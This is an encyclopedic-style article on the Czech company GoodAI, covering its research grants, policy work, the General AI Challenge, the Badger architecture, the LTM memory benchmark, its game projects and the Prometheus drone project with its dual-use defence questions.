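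By May 2021, GoodAI had awarded over $650,000 to nine projects, all of it Rosa's money, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. The total eventually reached $900,000, three times the original fund. GoodAI no longer makes new grants.

GoodAI's funding was closer to a research contract than a gift. Every project had to advance Badger, the company's own design for a learning system. Recipients reported twice a year and gave GoodAI a non-exclusive licence to use and develop whatever they produced, so they remained free to use their own results. Will Millership of GoodAI told VentureBeat that the company worked to have the intellectual property shared, which did not necessarily mean "completely open".

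GoodAI credits the grants with eight published papers. How much of this work depended on GoodAI is hard to know, because large university laboratories usually have several sources of money. The paper closest to AI safety came from Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, who asked when a physical system can be said to have beliefs and goals. They require that the system's internal state can be interpreted as beliefs about a world it can't fully observe, and that these beliefs change with new evidence according to the rules of probability. The system must also act in the best way for some goal, given those beliefs. An observer could then describe a machine as pursuing a goal without finding the goal written down anywhere inside it.

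The 14 research topics that GoodAI suggested to applicants included recursive self-improvement, despite Rosa's earlier doubts about how to control it, but not safety. GoodAI did touch on control in one of its longer research questions, which was how agents that invent their own goals could still satisfy someone else's intention. But it was now spending far more on making AI more capable than the $15,000 it had awarded for ideas about the AI race.

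The grants helped GoodAI build a network. Three of its staff, Afanasjeva, Jan Feyereisl and Martin Poliak, joined two Google researchers and Jitka Čejková of the University of Chemistry and Technology in Prague to prepare "From Cells to Societies: Collective Learning Across Scales", a workshop at the 2022 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop covered how groups in nature could inspire new ways to make machines learn. Mikolov, Alet, Biehl, Soros and Böhmer were also involved. Čejková had been general chair of ALIFE 2021, a conference on artificial life. GoodAI also worked with Sorbonne University on VeriDream, an EU-funded robotics project.

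### Policy work through Marek Havrda

Most of GoodAI's dealings with governments went through Havrda. He began working with the company in 2016, while on long-term leave from the European Commission, where he had helped assess the likely effects of new laws. A 2018 speaker biography, *Marek Havrda*, also describes him as a former adviser to the Czech finance and education ministries and a member of the board that advises the Czech government on the impact of draft legislation. These positions made him a well-connected adviser for GoodAI, but he held them as an expert in his own right, and his advice to the government did not necessarily reflect the company's views or concern AI.

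He represented GoodAI at several international meetings. In 2019, he chaired a subcommittee on economic and social change at the World Government Summit and co-chaired a working group on AI ethics at a summit run by the news organization POLITICO. GoodAI's *AI Policy and Society* lists both roles. In early 2020, he presented a plan for "practical AI" to an expert network of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. That February, he ran a workshop in Brussels with the City of Prague and Wendell Wallach of Yale University to prepare for an international congress on AI governance.

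When UNESCO's member countries endorsed global rules on AI ethics in November 2021, GoodAI announced that it had contributed to them. This is the company's strongest claim to influence. The rules oppose using AI for social scoring (rating people on their behaviour) and for mass surveillance. However, GoodAI was only one contributor to a negotiation among governments, and no particular passage is known to be its work.

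GoodAI's influence on Czech policy is also hard to establish. The Czech government published its national AI strategy about a week before the prg.ai launch, and a deputy minister explained at the event how the strategy and prg.ai fitted together. Havrda spoke there too, which shows that GoodAI had access to policymakers but not that he changed the strategy. Nothing ties GoodAI to a specific provision of a Czech or European law.

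### Who does this work now

By 2026, universities and public bodies were leading much of Czech AI. A National Centre for Artificial Intelligence opened at CTU to connect research with the needs of the state and industry in nine areas, including healthcare, transport and energy. Ten prg.ai members and partners take part, according to *prg.ai newsletter #60*, and prg.ai is the only non-profit representative. Lukáš Kačena, a former director of prg.ai, is the government's commissioner for AI. The Czech Telecommunication Office has been hiring a team to enforce part of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

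A public map of Czech AI now has 507 entries. It mixes companies with research groups and other initiatives across the country, so it can't show whether prg.ai reached its target of 50 new companies a year.

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University works on AI safety. Jan Kulveit, who co-founded it, was previously a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The group studies the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as a person and an AI, or a company and a government. In its founding announcement, it argued that researchers usually study one such boundary and assume that the others have little effect on it. The group wants to understand how the problems at different boundaries affect each other. GoodAI's earlier race workshops dealt with the boundary between rival developers.

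CTU also has people working on safety and ethics. Vojta Kovařík of CTU spoke at the 2025 summer school alongside Kulveit and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Josef Šivic leads the Prague unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, which in 2026 invited people to a workshop on safe and trustworthy AI. A smaller group, Responsible AI in Prague, brings together researchers and students to study fairness and explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand (AIC's *Responsible AI in Prague*).

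Romportl, the guest who had told journalists before HLAI that the risk was worth taking, still speaks about AI to the Czech public. In September 2026, after a talk in Ostrava that his interviewer called frightening, he said that estimates such as a 10% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI within a decade had long been around in the field. He also worried about dictatorships, arguing in Impuls' *Pokud vznikne psychopatická AI, jsme v loji všichni. Ale ještě máme šanci* that they have tended to be unable to innovate, and that AI could remove that weakness and make such a regime permanent.

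None of these people was on the GoodAI team that ran HLAI 2018. Some may still have worked at GoodAI, which employed many others over the years, but the best-documented safety work in Prague began at the effective altruism association and its summer school and continued at Charles University, not at GoodAI.

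## From general AI research to games and drones

GoodAI planned for agents in the School for AI to reuse each skill to learn the next, which it called gradual learning. Rosa told Red Herring in 2017 that demonstrating this ability was the next step towards general AI. Most learning systems of the time were bad at this. A neural network that learned a second task often lost its ability to do the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In the first round of the General AI Challenge, GoodAI asked outsiders to build systems that were better at gradual learning.

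### The first round of the Challenge

Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, defined gradual learning by counting steps. Suppose an agent has to learn three tasks, A, B and C. Let S(C) be the number of steps a new agent needs to solve C, and S(C | A, B) the number it needs after learning A and B. An agent that learns gradually should satisfy

S(C | A, B) < S(C)

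It must also remember. After it has learned C, solving B again may take at most a fixed multiple, c, of the steps it took before:

S(B | A, B, C) ≤ c × S(B | A, B)

Feyereisl and colleagues accepted that an agent could pass the first test without truly learning gradually, so they treated a pass as evidence rather than proof.

In the competition, an agent exchanged text characters with a simulated environment, which rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones. The agent received no signal when one task ended and another began. To finish a task, it had to solve several versions in a row, each within a limited number of steps. The easiest tasks taught basic skills, while the harder ones involved simple grammar, such as deciding whether a string of characters fitted a pattern. An educated person would find these easy, but they were extremely hard for an agent that started with no knowledge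 and got few rewards.

The secret test curriculum was harder than the public training tasks, partly because GoodAI had added a "scrambler" to encourage general solutions. The agent that finished it in the fewest steps within 24 hours would win $15,000.

*Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that over 500 people from 56 countries registered for the round. They sent in 13 submissions, including eight working agents, but none finished the curriculum. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports that the best agent came close to completing 25% of the tasks, and that some agents spent the full 24 hours on the first task.

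The judges could also award prizes for the best idea, but they chose no winner there either. They thought the top four entries were too close in quality to rank and all needed more work. They split the $7,000 second prize among these four entrants: Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut; Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer; Andreas Ipp, a physicist; and Susumu Katayama, an AI researcher.

The round showed that the problem was hard, but it was a weak test of whether gradual learning could work. Del Campo Novales found the competition two months before the deadline and built his agent in about 150 hours of spare time. GoodAI kept the unsolved tasks secret because it planned to repeat the round in 2018, but there is no sign that the repeat took place.

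### The prize money

The traceable prizes from the whole Challenge are this $7,000 and the $15,000 for ideas about the AI race, a total of $22,000, or 0.44% of the promised $5 million. GoodAI also supported the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest that gave AI agents tests designed for animals, but GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* gives no amount.

Part of the gap exists because GoodAI kept $43,000 of the first round's $50,000 when nobody met the standard, which is how a prize should work. The rest exists because GoodAI didn't hold the later rounds. Even with the $900,000 from GoodAI Grants, a separate programme, the total would be about 18% of the pledge.

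### Badger

GoodAI's most developed technical proposal came in December 2019. *BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019) described an agent made of many small units called experts. Every expert follows the same policy, usually a small neural network, but has its own memory. The experts send each other messages and update their memories in response. Rosa later compared them to neurons that have the same DNA but are in different states.

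Training happens in two loops. The outer loop, which resembles evolution, adjusts the shared policy over many tasks to find one that helps the agent adapt quickly. The inner loop, which resembles a lifetime, keeps that policy frozen, so the agent can learn a new task only through its experts' messages and memories. Because the experts are copies, GoodAI hoped to make an agent more capable by adding more of them, without training it again.

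The main experiment was a guessing game. An agent with three experts had to find three hidden numbers, using an error signal that showed how far off it was. Only one expert received the signal, and it had to pass what it learned on to the others. When GoodAI trained the agent to be right at the last step, its guesses swung back and forth until they hit the target at the end, but when GoodAI trained it to be right as soon as possible, it moved to the target and stayed there.

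A second version varied how many numbers the agent had to find. After training on three to six numbers, the agent beat simple baselines with up to ten, although its accuracy fell. Without an easier first stage of training, it got stuck giving the same average value for every number.

These experiments showed that a group of identical experts can learn something new while their shared policy stays fixed. But they did not show that one policy could handle unfamiliar kinds of problems, which was the reason for building Badger. Rosa and colleagues called the experiments toy tasks and wrote that the policies had probably absorbed details of their training and would not work beyond it.

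Rosa (2019) announced on his blog that he was doubling his yearly funding for GoodAI and planning a third Challenge round, about Badger. That round is not known to have opened.

GoodAI funded many of the people who built on Badger. In 2021, it announced a grant for Rolando Estrada and Blake Camp to combine Badger's principles with their work on continual learning. Sebastian Risi of the IT University of Copenhagen received a grant to grow neural networks from simple cells that follow shared rules, according to GoodAI's *Policy Learning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2022).

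Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who were outside this group, cited Badger as related work in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) but developed their own method. They replaced each connection in a neural network with a tiny network, and all the tiny networks shared about 2,400 parameters. After training on images of handwritten digits, the system could learn to recognize pictures of clothing with no change to those parameters. Rosa and colleagues had listed standard tests of this kind as a next step for Badger. Kirsch and Schmidhuber called their result a proof of concept on small problems, but it was stronger evidence for a similar idea than the guessing game.

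In a 2022 interview with prg.ai, Marek Rosa said that other researchers had received Badger well but that it "hasn't caused a revolution". The harshest criticism he had heard was that GoodAI hadn't yet proved Badger more efficient than the alternatives. He agreed that it had produced no practical results, and he valued it mainly as a common language for discussing general AI. He said GoodAI had planned experiments to answer the criticism.

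### Language models and memory

By then GoodAI was also changing direction. It had been working on a game in which players would train AI characters, and Rosa told prg.ai that the team had recently switched to pre-trained language models. A player could now tell a character in ordinary words to pick up an axe, and might have to persuade or flatter it first. Using a model that another company had already trained let GoodAI skip most of the long education that Rosa had planned in the School for AI.

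GoodAI remained interested in continual learning, which now became largely a problem of memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the model loses the earlier parts. GoodAI built a memory system that stores old messages in a searchable database and keeps important facts on a scratchpad that always stays in the context window.

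*Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the LTM (long-term memory) Benchmark to test such systems. It mixes 11 kinds of test in a single long conversation, whereas most earlier benchmarks gave a model one long prompt and a question. In one test, the user might add toothpaste to a shopping list, talk about something else, change the list several times and then ask what is on it. In another, the agent has to work out the details of a secret meeting from three cryptic messages.

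The table gives some of the scores, out of 11. The last three columns show how much conversation each test was spread over, in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model | Context window | Tests given separately | 120,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with GoodAI's memory | 8,000 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
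| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 turbo with GoodAI's memory | 16,384 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus with GoodAI's memory | 16,384 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

GoodAI's memory system helped most when the conversation was too long for the model's context window. At 120,000 tokens, GPT-4 turbo and Claude 3 Opus did better without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole conversation, beat every memory agent at all three lengths. At the benchmark's launch, GoodAI reported that its agents scored 13% better than GPT-4 turbo on one large test for less than 16% of the cost.

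Some models scored much lower when the tests were mixed, even in short conversations. Llama 3's score fell from 8.2 out of 11 to 1.9 out of 10 when the tests were spread over only 2,000 tokens, well within its context window. GPT-4 turbo's score fell much less. This is probably the benchmark's most useful finding, because it means a model can do well on separate questions and still do badly in an ordinary conversation that changes subject. The scores are rough, since each test ran only three times in a standard run and the automatic grader made mistakes.

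Other researchers know of the benchmark, but there is little sign that they use it. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), a survey, lists it among tests of agent memory. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) compared eight memory systems on other benchmarks.

### AI People

GoodAI put language-model characters into its own game, AI People. It closed the game indefinitely on 30 April 2025 and offered players refunds. In GoodAI's *AI People* (2025), the company said that it wanted to make the game more engaging and meaningful and that the project was "very much alive", but it gave no date for the game's return.

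Rosa also plans computer-controlled characters for the Space Engineers series. In November 2025, a player asked about adding GoodAI's drone technology to the game's pirates. Another player replied that running a language model inside every character would require far more powerful computers than people have at home. Rosa answered that the team already had some prototypes, but he did not explain how it would solve that problem.

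### Prometheus

Rosa told prg.ai in 2022 that GoodAI was starting to look at drones as a practical use for its research on groups of agents. An early product, Groundstation, let language-model agents fly simulated drones from written instructions. GoodAI's *About Us* describes the plan to use swarms of small, cheap drones instead of a single large, expensive one.

In *Prometheus*, Rosa (2025) announced the next stage that November. In four months, four engineers had built two prototype drones and a dock where a drone could recharge itself. The drones could take off, fly indoors, avoid obstacles and land without a pilot or GPS.

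Software on the drone describes in text what the camera sees and what the goal is. The language model replies with a command such as "move to this position" or "land", and a separate controller carries it out by running the motors. This division makes sense because a language model is good at interpreting an instruction like "search the second floor" but too slow and unpredictable to keep a drone in the air.

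The announced swarms were supposed to need no signal, but the prototypes still needed a connection because their language model ran in the cloud. When a reader pointed this out, Rosa replied that GoodAI was working on fitting a smaller model on the drone. GoodAI had also not yet flown several drones together in real buildings. Rosa mentioned other limits, including short flights and trouble with glass.

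GoodAI reported more tests in 2026. On 2 April, GoodAI (2026) described a drone navigating a simulation built from scans of the company's offices. Five days later, GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2026) reported that a person had used a few mouse clicks to direct a real drone through a window, through smoke and narrow corridors, and back outside. In June, GoodAI (2026) announced a second version of the prototype and invited fire brigades and other organizations to try it. The product page, GoodAI's *Prometheus*, includes an AI-generated concept video of a swarm helping firefighters. It also describes a language model on board each drone, but its roadmap puts this in the last of three phases.

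Rosa is turning the project into a separate business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, and looking for outside investors. The project would then no longer depend entirely on his money, but it would face the commercial pressure he had wanted to keep out of GoodAI's research.

### Defence work and the call for a ban

In August 2017, GoodAI announced its support for a ban on "killer robots", weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control (GoodAI, 2017). Leaders of 116 companies had signed an open letter to the United Nations, and the copy published by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2017) lists Rosa among them. The letter ends with a milder appeal than GoodAI's headline, a request that governments find a way to protect people from the dangers of these weapons.

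Rosa told Red Herring he worried that somebody could make millions of cheap, intelligent drones, fit them with explosives and send them out to find and destroy targets. He also worried about people turning civilian machines, such as driverless cars, into weapons.

Eight years later, he listed "defense and logistics in contested or jammed environments" among the uses for Prometheus. On its product page, GoodAI calls the system "dual-use by design", invites investment from defence-focused funds, and limits defence work to uses that fit European security and democratic values.

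This does not reverse the 2017 position. The announcement does not describe a weapon, and it lists rescue and industrial inspection before defence. GoodAI says it will start with civilian customers. An army could use the drones to map a building or deliver medical supplies without breaking a ban on autonomous weapons.

But Rosa's own warning applies to the technology. A drone that can enter a building and find people without a pilot already does much of what his imagined weapon would have to do. GoodAI promises that a human in command will set the goals and limits. If the drone loses its signal, which is the situation Prometheus is meant for, that person can't call it back. GoodAI also hopes to license the software to other drone makers, which would make its use harder to control. A rule against arming the drones would help, but the product page doesn't include one.

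GoodAI argues that this technology will exist anyway, so what matters is who builds it and where. Rosa had made much the same argument for building general AI.

### Criticisms of the general AI ambition

VentureBeat reported in 2021 that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought general intelligence doesn't exist, because even human intelligence is a collection of specialized abilities. His objection was to the goal of general AI, not to GoodAI in particular. GoodAI's answer was that a general AI doesn't need to know everything, but must be able to keep learning, set itself goals and apply what it learns to new problems. This is a reasonable reply, since a system could be very useful across many kinds of work without being general in LeCun's strict sense.

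GoodAI's history raises more specific doubts, though these are an interpretation of events, not a particular critic's published views. One is that the company had too little money and computing power. The Badger report estimated that its two loops could require 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Rosa and colleagues answered that this might be worthwhile as a one-time expense if it made everyone's later training 5% faster. That may be true, but someone would still have to fund the initial training. GoodAI's largest prototypes had only about 100 experts, while it hoped to study thousands.

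GoodAI also produced more plans than results. It followed its 2016 framework and roadmap with the Badger proposal, and then with a new roadmap in which GoodAI (2021) set out four research areas and the requirements for a future system. Rosa told prg.ai in 2022 that the company was still at the beginning and could not prove its vision correct. He had wanted to work on general AI from the start, even if that left GoodAI "completely stuck for the first five years". Basic research needs this kind of patience, but GoodAI was already eight years old at the time of the interview.

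GoodAI's changes of project are easier to defend. Rosa argued that work on narrow AI produces tools for general AI, and that drones would apply GoodAI's research on cooperating agents. Even so, the link between Badger and Prometheus is weak. Badger was supposed to discover its own way of learning, whereas Prometheus gets its reasoning from an existing language model. Rosa had also told prg.ai that researchers should choose projects because other people aren't doing them, a reason that hardly applies to language-model agents.

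These models have made GoodAI dependent on larger companies, but they also made it possible for four engineers to build so much in four months. The models' abilities have grown quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluator METR (November 2026) rated models by the length of task they complete in half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 this was about an hour, on largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. This progress supports Rosa's belief that AI could become much more general, but it came from other companies' large neural networks and not from Badger. GoodAI can use the new models in its drones and games, but its competitors can use them too.
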